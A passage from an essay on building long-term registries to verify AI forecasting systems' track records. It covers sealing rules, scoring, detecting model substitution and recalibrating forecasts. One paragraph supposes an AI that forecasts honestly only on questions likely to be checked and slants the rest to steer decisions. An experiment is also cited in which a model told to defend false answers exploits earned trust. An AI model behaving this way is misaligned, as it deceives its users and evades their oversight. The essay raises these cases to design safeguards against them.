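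Finally, the registry has to penalise missing forecasts heavily enough that hiding a bad one doesn't help. ForecastBench fills in 50% when a system skips a question. This is reasonable because the system decides whether to skip before it knows the outcome. The same rule would fail if entrants could decide after the outcome whether to reveal a sealed forecast. Suppose an event has a 50% chance and an entrant commits to 90%. If the event happens, the entrant reveals the forecast and scores 0.01. If it doesn't, the entrant hides the forecast and scores 0.25 instead of 0.81. The average is 0.13, much better than the 0.25 that an honest forecaster would expect. Giving missing forecasts a score of 1 removes this advantage, since no forecast can score worse.

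This strict penalty could also ruin the record of an entrant that only lost a salt, so the registry should keep an encrypted backup. The penalty deters only entrants who care about the identity they used. If registering a new name is easy, an advisor with a bad record can abandon its old one and start again.

### Sealed or open forecasts

Requiring advisors to reveal all forecasts soon after the deadline solves much of the problem for slow questions. If an advisor has to reveal its forecast for 2037 in January 2027, it can't yet know whether hiding it would help. Nobody has to keep a salt secure for ten years. The revealed forecasts can also inform decisions before the outcome is known, and evaluators can immediately check them against one another and against early indicators.

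There are still good reasons to seal some forecasts. Before the entry deadline, sealing stops rivals from copying. A company may want to sell its forecasts before giving them away. A published forecast can also change the outcome, as when a warning that a bank may fail frightens its depositors. Arbiters can settle an ambiguous question more fairly if they don't know which answer would help which advisor, but publishing the forecasts would let them find out.

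For most long-range advice, the best compromise is probably to seal forecasts until the entry deadline and open them all the next day. If a forecast has to stay sealed longer, the registry can publish the question, the entrant and the release date. Users would then know that the forecast exists and count it as missing if it never appears.

### What registration has changed in science

Researchers can also be tempted to choose what to report after seeing the results. A trial of a heart drug might measure deaths, strokes, blood pressure and many other outcomes, and at least one could improve by chance. Registration requires researchers to name their main outcome in advance.

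*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements that a US government institute had funded to treat or prevent heart disease. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards (8%). Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

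In 12 of the 25 later trials, at least one other heart-related outcome improved significantly. Without registration, the researchers could have presented that outcome as the main result, and the share of successful trials might have looked similar to the share before 2000.

Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the drop. Every registered trial was also recent, so their data can't separate the effect of registration from that of other changes around 2000. They found no sign that later trials used tougher comparisons, since about 60% of earlier trials and 64% of later ones used a placebo. But ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an additional benefit.

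For a registered report, a journal reviews the study plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found that the first hypothesis was supported in 44% of 71 registered reports in psychology, compared with 96% of 152 ordinary papers. According to the paper, reduced publication bias and fewer false positives are a plausible explanation. Researchers may also have chosen the format for hypotheses they already doubted, which would widen the gap.

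Registration without guaranteed publication has a weaker record. When researchers matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar unregistered ones, they found no lower share of positive results in the preregistered group, although its samples were typically larger. The contrast suggests that a dated plan helps less if its author can still decide whether to publish the results. This supports requiring entrants to reveal their forecasts, though the comparisons used different samples and methods.

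Someone also has to compare the final report with the registration. In 2009 Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues did this for 147 adequately registered medical trials and found that in 46 (31%), the published main outcomes differed from the registered ones. They could determine the effect of the change in 23 of those trials, and in 19 of the 23 it favoured a statistically significant result. A forecasting registry can avoid relying on such checks by calculating the scores itself from the registered rule.

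The fall in positive findings shows how registration may have affected scientific claims about treatments and hypotheses, but it doesn't measure how much AI companies exaggerate their forecasting records. Forecasts are easier to check in one way, because their outcomes are usually public events, while researchers often collect their own data. But it is easier to make many forecasts and publish only the best, because forecasts are much cheaper than trials. Each of the heart trials cost more than $500,000 a year, so nobody could have run 1,024 of them in secret. At $8 each, the price of FutureSearch's answer about colds, 1,024 forecasts would cost about $8,200.

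## Who could keep the record for decades while the models change?

A forecast due in 2036 will resolve after the model that made it has been retired. Anthropic released Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and retired it in January 2026, according to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. At that pace, a developer would retire five models in a row before a ten-year forecast resolved. Whoever keeps the record has to decide what it covers and still be around when the forecasts resolve.

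### What the record belongs to

A registry could attach a record to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), to a whole forecasting system, or to the method a developer uses to build successive systems.

| Record of | What good results show | What a user can infer about the successor |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | This model forecast well with the tools it had | Almost nothing, because the successor has different weights |
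| A forecasting system | This combination of model, prompts and search forecast well | Little, until both have answered the same questions |
| A developer's method | The developer has repeatedly built accurate systems | It will probably be accurate too, if the same people build and test it in the same way |

Weights are the easiest of the three to define, but they alone don't determine the forecasts. Bosse and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro answer 500 questions twice. Its Brier score was 0.141 with ordinary research and 0.132 when it also had forecasts for three to five smaller questions about each one. The second round of research came two days later, which may have helped slightly. The 0.009 improvement is more than half the 0.015 gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 on the full set of questions.

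A record of the whole system covers what users consult, but every change of prompt or search tool starts a new record with no resolved forecasts. A record of the developer's method can grow for decades, but it has to include the developer's failed systems, and it loses its meaning if the people behind the method leave. Scientific American (2026) reported that Google DeepMind broke up the team behind AlphaFold, its program for predicting protein shapes. A forecasting company could likewise keep its name and record after losing the team that earned them.

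The best solution is to store every forecast under its exact system version, link each developer's versions, and have each new version answer the same questions as the old one for a while. If the two versions are equally accurate but typically differ by 5 percentage points on even-odds questions, the earlier formula implies that about 155 resolved questions give an 80% chance of ruling out that the new version is worse by 0.01. These questions can resolve within months, so the test shows only whether the new version has kept the old one's short-range skill.

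### Checking which model answered

If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can hash the files and compare the result with the registered hash. Users of a private model see only the answers it returns through an API, the interface programs use to send it requests. The provider could save money by answering with a cheaper model.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested whether text alone reveals such a switch. Their classifiers, trained to tell models from compressed versions of the same models, were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model for its name doesn't help, because the provider can instruct it to give a different one. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

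Detecting a change in an AI service is easier than identifying the model behind it. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 API services for more than four months in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). Every hour, they sent each service the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the first token of its reply. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 services, and 34 of those changes affected models with published weights. They found none on OpenAI's 19 services. The method costs about 14 cents per service per year at GPT-4.1's prices, but it can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and only 23% of the services they could reach through one large gateway return the necessary probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) demonstrates a method that needs only the text of replies on 131 services.

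*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, is designed to detect providers that use a substitute model for only some answers. It calculates how unlikely each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. A provider's legitimate settings tend to shift these scores together, so the method adjusts for a common shift and counts the answers that remain very unlikely. When a substitute model wrote 10% of the answers, 200 requests were enough to detect it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 tests. In one of the other three, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the method never detected it. The auditor needs the claimed model's weights, so outsiders can't use this method on private models.

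The risk is greatest with unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited 24 model services from three resellers, and 11 failed a test of the model's identity. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers. The researchers caution that such tests can suggest substitution but not prove it. A registry should accept forecasts only through the developer's own service or a documented reseller.

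Even an honest developer may use two models under one name. Anthropic explains on a help page that safety checks can pass a request from Claude Fable 5 to an Opus model, and that users can see when this happens. At launch, at least 95% of sessions used only Fable's responses, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). The checks also change, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says a new one flags more harmless requests during coding and debugging. Forecasts about cyberattacks could plausibly trigger such checks, so the registry needs a log of which model answered each question.

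Secure hardware could provide stronger evidence of a model's identity. Cai and colleagues discuss chips with a protected area that can certify which model is running inside it. Providers would have to adopt these chips, and a registry could require them for its highest grade of verification.

### Keeping retired models

Anthropic promises in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of all publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. In the blog post *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, thezvi says this is more than they had seen from any other AI company.

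If old models are preserved, an auditor could give the version named in the registry its original inputs and check that its answers resemble the registered forecasts. Researchers could also use the preserved models for the long-horizon tests described earlier. Both uses require the old prompts and software as well as the weights, and the audit also requires saved copies of the pages the system read.

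Anthropic also interviews models before retiring them, about their development and use and any preferences they have. But a model interviewed in 2036 about a forecast it made in 2026 wouldn't remember making it, so it would produce a new explanation rather than its original reasoning. The registry should save the system's reasoning on the day of the forecast.

The promise has limits, partly because a company may close before its models' forecasts resolve. Anthropic says that the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to the number of models, and although it still offers Opus 3, it doesn't promise to do the same for every model. *On model weight preservation* argues that a company might have to destroy the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model, in case someone stole them or the model escaped. A registry therefore needs a record that people can check without rerunning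 old models.

### Who does which job

Keeping a record involves setting questions, receiving forecasts, resolving the questions and auditing the results. Someone who does all four can make the record look better at any stage. CASP (2026), a biennial contest in which research groups predict the structures of proteins and other large molecules, separates these jobs unusually well. Laboratories supply unpublished structures that they have measured or soon will. The organisers collect the predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the measurements. Assessors may not compete in the parts they assess.

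| Arrangement | Sets questions | Receives forecasts | Resolves | Makes an audit possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus's FutureEval | Metaculus | Metaculus | Metaculus | Published results |
| ForecastBench | A program, using markets and public data | Forecasting Research Institute | The same markets and data sources | Public forecasts and code |
| Long Bets | The predictor, with the host's approval | Long Now Foundation | The bettors if they agree, otherwise the foundation | A permanent public page |
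| State of AI Report | Its authors | Its authors | Its authors | Published reasons for each grade |
| Clinical trial registries | The researchers, by naming a main outcome | The registry | The researchers, by publishing results | The dated registration |
| CASP | Laboratories with unpublished structures | The organisers | Independent assessors | Public predictions and scores |

The State of AI Report (2026) shows how much a track record depends on who grades the predictions. It publishes about ten predictions a year and grades them itself the next year. Of the 69 graded so far, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. The success rate is 48% if the partial results count as misses and 67% if they count as hits. The report never edits the original wording, and it advises readers to treat the partial grades with suspicion. But the predictions have no probabilities, so nobody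 can calculate a Brier score or check their calibration.

ForecastBench has a stricter timetable. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds explain in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* that the organisers publish every team's forecasts one day after the deadline and start resolving them after 14 days. Taking outcomes from outside sources limits the organisers' discretion, but any mistake a market makes in resolving its own questions carries over to the benchmark.

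Long Bets is the only one of the six designed for questions that resolve very slowly. Under the Long Now Foundation's *The Rules of Long Bets*, a prediction must run for at least two years, and a $50 fee keeps it online "in perpetuity". If someone challenges it, each side stakes at least $200 for charity. The foundation decides who won if the bettors disagree or have died. If the winner's charity no longer exists, the foundation can choose a similar one. All bets are at even odds, so the record shows who won but not how confident they were. Gwern, in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, complains that the site has few predictions.

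CASP has lasted since 1994, and two of its founders still sit on its five-person organising committee. Under its rules, assessors may add new measures but, where possible, also apply the previous contest's criteria to show what difference the change makes. That would have exposed a drift like the one in ForecastBench's index. But CASP's assessors receive a laboratory measurement within months, while a registry of slow forecasts may have to find its own evidence after ten years.

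### Resolving a question after ten years

In February 2011 the web developer Jeremy Keith predicted on Long Bets that the web address of his prediction would stop working within eleven years. The Long Now Foundation's *A Long Bet on Link Rot Is Resolved* reports that the address still worked in February 2022, so he lost. This is weak evidence about web pages in general, because the foundation had promised to preserve that one.

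Most questions depend on sources that nobody has promised to preserve. An expert checked 100 short-range questions for Bosse and colleagues. The government shutdown mentioned earlier voided one, and the sources named in two others never published the figures. If one question in 100 lost its source every three months, about a third would lose theirs within ten years. One shutdown is far too little evidence to estimate the real rate, but even a low rate adds up over time, so each question needs a backup source and regular saved copies of the main one.

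Definitions can change even when a source survives. Suppose a health agency counts respiratory infections from doctors' reports in 2027 and adds home tests in 2033. The published rate could rise even if people fall ill less often. The registry should save the 2027 definition with the question. If the agency publishes both counts for a year and the new one is 20% higher, arbiters can divide later figures by 1.2, though the ratio may change over time. Without an overlap, they may have to void the question.

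Voiding questions can also bias a record. A company whose nasal spray fails may close down its trial website, which makes "no" answers harder to confirm than "yes" answers. The registry can check how much this matters by counting all void questions first as yes and then as no. Bosse and colleagues put Metaculus's historical rate of void questions at about 8%, which would be 28 out of 350. If the advisor's forecast on each of those 28 questions had been 10% and the market's 15%, the advisor's average edge over all 350 would differ by 0.008 between the two counts.

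Disputes over wording are common even on short-term questions. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* cites recurring arguments over how Polymarket and Kalshi resolve their questions as a problem. Over ten years, arbiters will probably have to clarify some questions while they are still open. They should publish each clarification with its date and, if it changes the meaning, treat the result as a new question. Otherwise, they could penalize an advisor in 2037 by scoring its 2027 forecast against a different question from the one it answered.

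### Questions that AI writes and resolves

A large registry needs more questions than a small staff can write. In late 2025, Bosse and colleagues automated the work with AI agents that read 2,500 news articles and company forecasts, searched the web and drafted 14,073 questions. Other agents rejected questions that were unclear, too easy or hard to resolve. Removing duplicates then left 1,499.

Three of the 100 questions the expert checked were void. The researchers estimate from this that 3.9% of the questions were flawed, with a 95% range of 1.1% to 8.4%. That range includes Metaculus's 8%, so the system may not be better than people. In a separate check, forecasters read 149 of the questions and judged 12 (8%) ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

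Three copies of an agent based on Gemini 3 Pro then resolved the questions, and a Claude Opus 4.5 agent joined them on the 131 where they disagreed. Compared with the expert's answers, the system made four errors in 100. It recorded one yes as no and one no as yes, and it answered two questions it should have voided. The Gemini agents alone would not have voided any of the 1,499 questions.

The agents struggled most to establish that something hadn't happened, such as that an obscure government office hadn't published a tender. Finding no news of a tender is weak evidence that none was published. This matters for long-range records because many ambitious predictions resolve as no. Newer models may do better, but the expert's checks took only 13 minutes per question on average, so it is practical for a registry to have people check the important cases.

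Gemini 3 Pro was also the most accurate forecaster in the study, and its errors as a resolver could have inflated its score. If a model misreads a source the same way when forecasting and when resolving, it will mark its own mistake as correct. Suppose Gemini says 95% and GPT-5 says 5%. A wrong resolution in Gemini's favour changes the difference between their Brier scores on that question by 1.8, so such errors on only 0.8% of questions could create Gemini's whole lead of 0.015. This is an extreme case, because both models used the same research and would rarely disagree so sharply.

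### What a 4% error rate does to a score

Suppose a forecaster says 95% on every question and is perfectly calibrated. With correct resolutions, the expected Brier score is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. If the resolver reverses 4% of outcomes at random, the share recorded as yes falls to

0.95 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.04 = 91.4%

and the expected score becomes

0.914 × 0.05² + 0.086 × 0.95² = 0.0799

The score is 68% worse although the forecasts haven't changed, and the forecaster now looks overconfident. For a calibrated forecast of p, reversing a share ε of outcomes adds ε(2p − 1)² to the expected score. For a 60% forecast, this adds only 0.0016, so the errors mainly worsen the scores of confident forecasters.

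These errors can also reverse a ranking. If the market's probability is 90% on the same questions, the 95% forecaster's true edge is 0.05² = 0.0025. With 4% of outcomes reversed, the expected edge is (0.90 − 0.914)² − (0.95 − 0.914)² = −0.0011, so on average the less accurate market would score better. Only two of the four errors Bosse and colleagues found were reversals, though, and at a 2% rate the forecaster would keep an expected edge of 0.0007.

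Auditors can catch most of these errors by rechecking the surprising outcomes. Out of 1,000 events forecast at 95%, 950 should happen. A resolver with a 4% error rate would record 38 of those as no and 2 of the other 50 as yes. Rechecking the 86 events recorded as no would find 38 of the 40 errors in about 19 hours, compared with 217 hours for rechecking everything. The two remaining errors improve the forecaster's score, so auditors should also check a random sample of the expected outcomes.

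### A design for a registry

A registry could combine CASP's separation of jobs with the permanence that Long Bets promises and the public data of ForecastBench.

| Job | Who does it | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Setting questions | A panel of people who need the answers, such as donors and health agencies, using AI drafts | No entrant may choose or edit questions |
| Receiving forecasts | The registry's own staff | They timestamp every forecast, open it after the deadline and penalise missing ones |
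| Resolving | Paid arbiters, with AI agents from at least three developers | Arbiters may not work for or invest in an entrant, and people settle any disagreement between the agents |
| Auditing | A separate institution with its own budget | It rechecks surprising outcomes and a random sample, and tests preserved models |

Most of the questions should resolve within a year, so that each new version of the system can be tested against the old one. The rest should run for five, ten and twenty years and cover many unrelated topics. Arbiters should serve fixed terms and shouldn't see the forecasts on a disputed question until they have ruled.

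When the registry opens a question, it should set aside the money to resolve it. Suppose a ten-year question will need five hours of arbiters' time at $100 an hour, in today's money. If investments earn 2% a year above inflation, the registry has to set aside $500 / 1.02¹⁰, or about $410. For 200 such questions a year, that is $82,000. Staff and archives cost more. An endowment that pays out 3% a year would need about $33 million to provide $1 million annually. AI companies could contribute, but no entrant should supply more than perhaps a tenth of the budget, and none should pay the auditor directly.

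Three libraries or archives in different countries should hold complete copies of the questions, forecasts, saved sources and scoring code. The registry's charter should name a successor and state when it takes over, for example if the registry fails to publish results for two years in a row. The successor would already have the records, the money for open questions and the legal right to continue. Developers would keep their own model weights, and the registry would keep the hashes and the developers' written promise to give auditors access.

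Companies also need a reason to take part, because a weak record could drive customers away. ForecastBench offers public recognition, and CASP lets groups speak at its conference only if they have described their methods. Early results on short questions would give a new company something to show within months. The strongest incentive would probably come from buyers. Registering clinical trials became normal after leading medical journals began requiring it for publication in 2005. Large funders or government departments could similarly refuse to pay for long-range forecasts that the seller hasn't registered.

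## How far should a decision-maker rely on forecasts that cannot yet be checked?

A registry can show a donor how accurate an advisor has been, but the donor still has to decide what to do when that advisor gives some event in 2040 a 90% chance. The donor can use the advisor's past errors to correct that number if those errors are relevant to this question.

### Correcting a stated probability

The usual correction adjusts a forecast's log-odds, the natural logarithm of its odds. A 50% chance has log-odds of zero. A 90% chance has odds of 9 to 1, so its log-odds are 2.20. Suppose past outcomes show that the advisor's long-range forecasts should have had only half their stated log-odds. Halving 2.20 gives 1.10, or odds of 3 to 1, so the donor should read 90% as 75%.

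The general formula, where p is the stated probability and P the corrected one, is

ln(P/(1 − P)) = a + b × ln(p/(1 − p))

A slope b below 1 makes forecasts less extreme, and a slope above 1 makes them more extreme. The intercept a shifts them all up or down. An analyst chooses the a and b that would have given the best logarithmic score on resolved forecasts.

The intercept matters for rare events. Halving the log-odds alone would turn the 7% forecast about colds into 22%, which is far too high if only 8% of ambitious health projects reach their goals. The donor should instead move the forecast's log-odds halfway towards those of the base rate. This would change 7% to 7.5%, and a 90% forecast for such a project to 47%.

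Long-range forecasts are sometimes underconfident. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, fitted this formula to trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. On Kalshi, the average slope was 0.99 in the last hour before a market closed and 1.32 more than a month before, so the early prices were too close to 50%. AI systems may instead be overconfident. In *LEAP* (2026), language models asked directly for a forecast were more overconfident than a method that combined separate judgements of the evidence, and the gap grew from 13 to 23 percentage points as the horizon lengthened. Recalibration may also achieve little. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, found no clear overall gain from recalibrating a system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

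The donor therefore has to measure the slope, and a few long-range outcomes aren't enough to do that. Suppose an advisor has said 90% or 10% on 20 independent questions, and the true slope is 0.5. The estimated slope would have a standard error of about 0.24 and a 95% range of 0.04 to 0.96. When the advisor says 90%, the true probability could then be anywhere from 52% to 89%.

### Borrowing from other questions

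When long-range outcomes are few, an analyst can combine them with the advisor's larger record on shorter questions. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, used a rule of this kind to combine language models' forecasts with outside forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical models. For each source of questions, they estimated the best weights twice, from that source's own n resolved questions and from all sources together. The source's own estimate counted for n/(n + 50) of the final weights. Until 150 questions had resolved in total, they kept the outside forecast unchanged.

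In a backtest on 4,974 questions, the best single model had a Brier score 25% worse than the recalibrated outside forecast. Adding the models still improved that forecast by 3.35%, with a 95% range of 1.8% to 4.9%. An advisor can therefore deserve some weight even if it is less accurate than the donor's existing forecast, as long as it tends to differ from that forecast in the right direction.

A decision-maker can apply the same rule to slopes. Suppose an advisor's many one-year forecasts have a slope of 0.9, while its ten resolved ten-year forecasts give an estimate of 0.3. The ten-year estimate gets a weight of 10/60, so the combined slope is 0.8, which lowers a 90% forecast to 85%.

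The choice of 50 in the rule depends on an assumption about how alike the two kinds of question are. In theory, the constant should be the variance of a slope estimated from one question (about 1.1 in the example above) divided by the variance of true slopes between kinds of question. That gives about 50 if slopes typically differ by 0.15. If they typically differ by 0.5, the constant should be about 4, which lowers the combined slope to 0.48 and adjusts a 90% forecast to 74%. More one-year questions can't settle which constant is right, because their results don't show how much slopes change with the horizon.

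Le's results suggest that the differences can be large:

| Kalshi markets | Slope 12 to 24 hours before closing | Slope more than a month before |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.48 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.05 | 1.74 |
| Weather | 0.91 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.89 | 0.96 |

Someone who knew only the day-ahead sports prices would have wrongly concluded that the early prices also needed almost no correction. Le's model also predicted these slopes poorly for a subject left out of the data.

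For the question about colds, "similar" could mean vaccine development, the adoption of consumer health products or philanthropic projects with bold targets. Each group has its own base rate and slope, and statistics can't determine which group the question belongs to. The donor can choose several plausible groups before seeing the forecast, make the correction with each and see whether the decision changes. The corrected forecasts will often differ by more than the statistical error within any one group.

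### Accurate only where someone checks

Recalibration assumes that an advisor makes the same kind of error on checked and unchecked questions. This assumption can be false even if nobody intends it to be. Turtel and colleagues trained their forecasting models on questions with horizons of 7 to 90 days and used the outcomes to correct the models' mistakes. Answers about 2040 can't yet be corrected this way, so other influences on training, such as users' preference for encouraging answers, could shape those answers more.

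A developer's interests could have a similar effect. An AI company might prefer its model to be optimistic about the company's products or pessimistic about regulation. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* also raises the possibility that governments will impose a bias, or that a model will pick one up from its training text. Finally, a system with aims of its own could judge from the resolution date alone which forecasts were likely to be checked, make those honestly, and use the trust it earned to steer decisions through the others.

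Short-term scores can't rule out a slant in an advisor's long-term forecasts. If an honest advisor and a slanted one give identical answers to every question that resolves within a year, they get identical scores, however many questions there are. A good record can even make a slant more likely, because it rules out incompetent advisors. Suppose 60% of advisors are incompetent, 36% are competent and honest, and 4% are competent and slanted. If all the competent advisors pass a test of short-range accuracy and the incompetent ones fail, the share who are competent and slanted rises from 4% of all advisors to 10% of those who pass.

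An experiment shows how an AI advisor could exploit a good track record. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed five reasoning questions with GPT-4.5, and the researchers told the model which answers to defend. Students learned the right answer after each discussion. When the model had been right four times and then argued for a false answer on the last question, students accepted it in 96% of 24 cases. When the model had been right only half the time, they accepted it in 71% of 21 cases. The groups are small, and the students had felt unsure about the last question, so many might have switched anyway.

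### Three safeguards and their limits

The donor can guard against one company's slant by consulting several advisors whose developers have different interests, but this does not help with errors that all the models share. The three older models that Spiro tested overestimated the chance of a "yes" by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points on average, so averaging their forecasts would still overestimate it by 11 points. The donor should also question each advisor separately. When Tiwari and colleagues showed a language model the outside forecast first, the improvement it could add fell by about half.

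Alexander suggests letting AI systems with different biases bet against each other and trusting the one that wins the others' money. That would work for questions that resolve soon, such as next year's election, but bets about 2040 wouldn't pay out until then, too late to help anyone who has to decide earlier which system to trust.

Early indicators fixed in advance limit how long a slant in an advisor's forecasts can go unnoticed. If an advisor favours nasal sprays, its forecasts for the spray trials will start to prove wrong within a few years. But an advisor could forecast every trial honestly and slant only the last step, from successful trials to fewer colds. Someone other than the advisor should therefore choose the indicators and include some that are as close to the final outcome as possible.

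When an advisor gives its reasons, a critic can check the sources, find a missing consideration or question an assumption. But reasons can also make bad advice more convincing. In a larger experiment by Jones and colleagues, the model always ended by arguing against an answer that the student had confidently got right. It changed 42% of answers through conversation, but only 17% when it stated the false answer without discussion. The stated reasons may also differ from what produced the forecast, as in the backtests where models used later knowledge without mentioning it. Asking an expert or a rival AI system to attack the reasons is safer than letting the advisor argue its case to the donor alone.

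### How people use AI forecasts

AI assistance can make people better forecasters. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, asked 991 people six questions about future events. Those with a strong AI assistant were 24% to 28% more accurate than a control group. Even an assistant that the researchers had instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates helped. When the researchers excluded one unusual question, the overconfident assistant improved accuracy by 29% and the other by 41%. The control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts, so the experiment doesn't compare AI with no AI.

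How people use AI assistance may matter more than whether they have it. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) had small teams forecast live Polymarket questions, then sorted the members who had AI by how they used it.

| Forecaster | Number | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
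| People who used AI to check an earlier guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with it | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 0.055 |

Those who used AI to confirm a guess did worse than if they had answered 50% every time. This is a pilot study, and there are reasons to be cautious about its numbers. Ming didn't assign people to different ways of using AI, so the differences in scores may come from the people themselves. Scores within each of the larger groups also vary surprisingly little, given that each is based on ten questions. Ming also excluded one participant for having a negative Brier score, but Brier scores can't be negative.

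People adjust their trust after errors if they find out about them. In the experiment with confidently held answers, students who saw the right answer after each conversation accepted the model's final false claim 67% of the time if it had been right before, and 21% if it had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. Even students who noticed the errors couldn't tell whether the model was mistaken or had been told to mislead them.

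People can also adjust their reliance too little after seeing errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. The participants then bid for the chance to use it on a task that paid 50 cents for success. They bid 27 cents on average after seeing one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. At the success rates they had just seen, the chance was worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. Bids may have been below these values because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and expected to do worse than the demonstration. But between one error and five, the average bid fell by 6 cents while the value fell by 20.

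A user of ten-year forecasts gets no feedback for ten years. Showing them the advisor's short-range scores would provide some feedback, but it would also lead them to trust the long-range forecasts of an advisor that is accurate only on short-range questions. An interface should therefore display, beside each forecast, the advisor's record on questions with the same subject and time horizon, even when that record is "0 resolved".

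### When is it reasonable to reject a forecast?

The two systems gave a US–China treaty to slow down AI a 1% and a 2.2% chance. Alexander set those forecasts aside as outside the systems' range, though in the same essay he worried about other people refusing to trust AI forecasters.

His reason is respectable. Neither system has a record on treaties of this kind, and he points out that AI experts have sometimes predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters. But that evidence is mostly about what AI can do, and this question depends mainly on what two governments will agree to.

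He also applied the reason inconsistently. The question about colds in 2040 is also out of range, but when the systems and a human superforecaster gave similar answers, he called the agreement "not bad". Distrusting a forecast is reasonable if the person would have distrusted a welcome answer equally. Someone who would have quoted a 60% forecast for the treaty to potential donors can't dismiss a 1% forecast because it looks too far ahead. The best protection against this inconsistency is to write down, before asking, which questions an advisor can be trusted on and how far.

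Reasonable distrust of the forecast also justifies only a limited change to Alexander's estimate. If the systems have no relevant record, that is a reason to move towards a base rate rather than towards the outcome he hopes for. If 3% of comparably ambitious treaties succeed, moving halfway from 1% on the log-odds scale gives 1.7%. To justify a much higher estimate, he would need specific evidence that the forecast did not account for, such as private knowledge of negotiations. He could also accept the 1% and keep supporting the campaign, if he thinks a treaty would be valuable enough to justify a long shot. If he rejects the forecast mainly to avoid making that argument, his reasoning is motivated.

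### Stakes and reversibility

How much the correction matters depends on what the decision-maker can undo. Suppose a health agency can spend $60 million now to build a factory for a nasal spray. The factory will be worth $80 million if the spray works and nothing if it doesn't. Or the agency can pay $10 million to reserve the site until the results of a decisive trial are in, and build only if the trial succeeds.

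| Chance that the spray works | Expected gain from building now | Expected gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, as stated | $12 million | $8 million |
| 75%, after halving the log-odds | $0 | $5 million |
| 52%, the low end of the earlier range | −$18 million | About $0.4 million |

An agency that accepts the advisor's forecast as stated should build now, and one that corrects it should wait. The choice changes at about 83%. But if the agency could resell a useless factory for $50 million, building now would be better in all three rows, so the agency wouldn't need to decide how far to trust the advisor.
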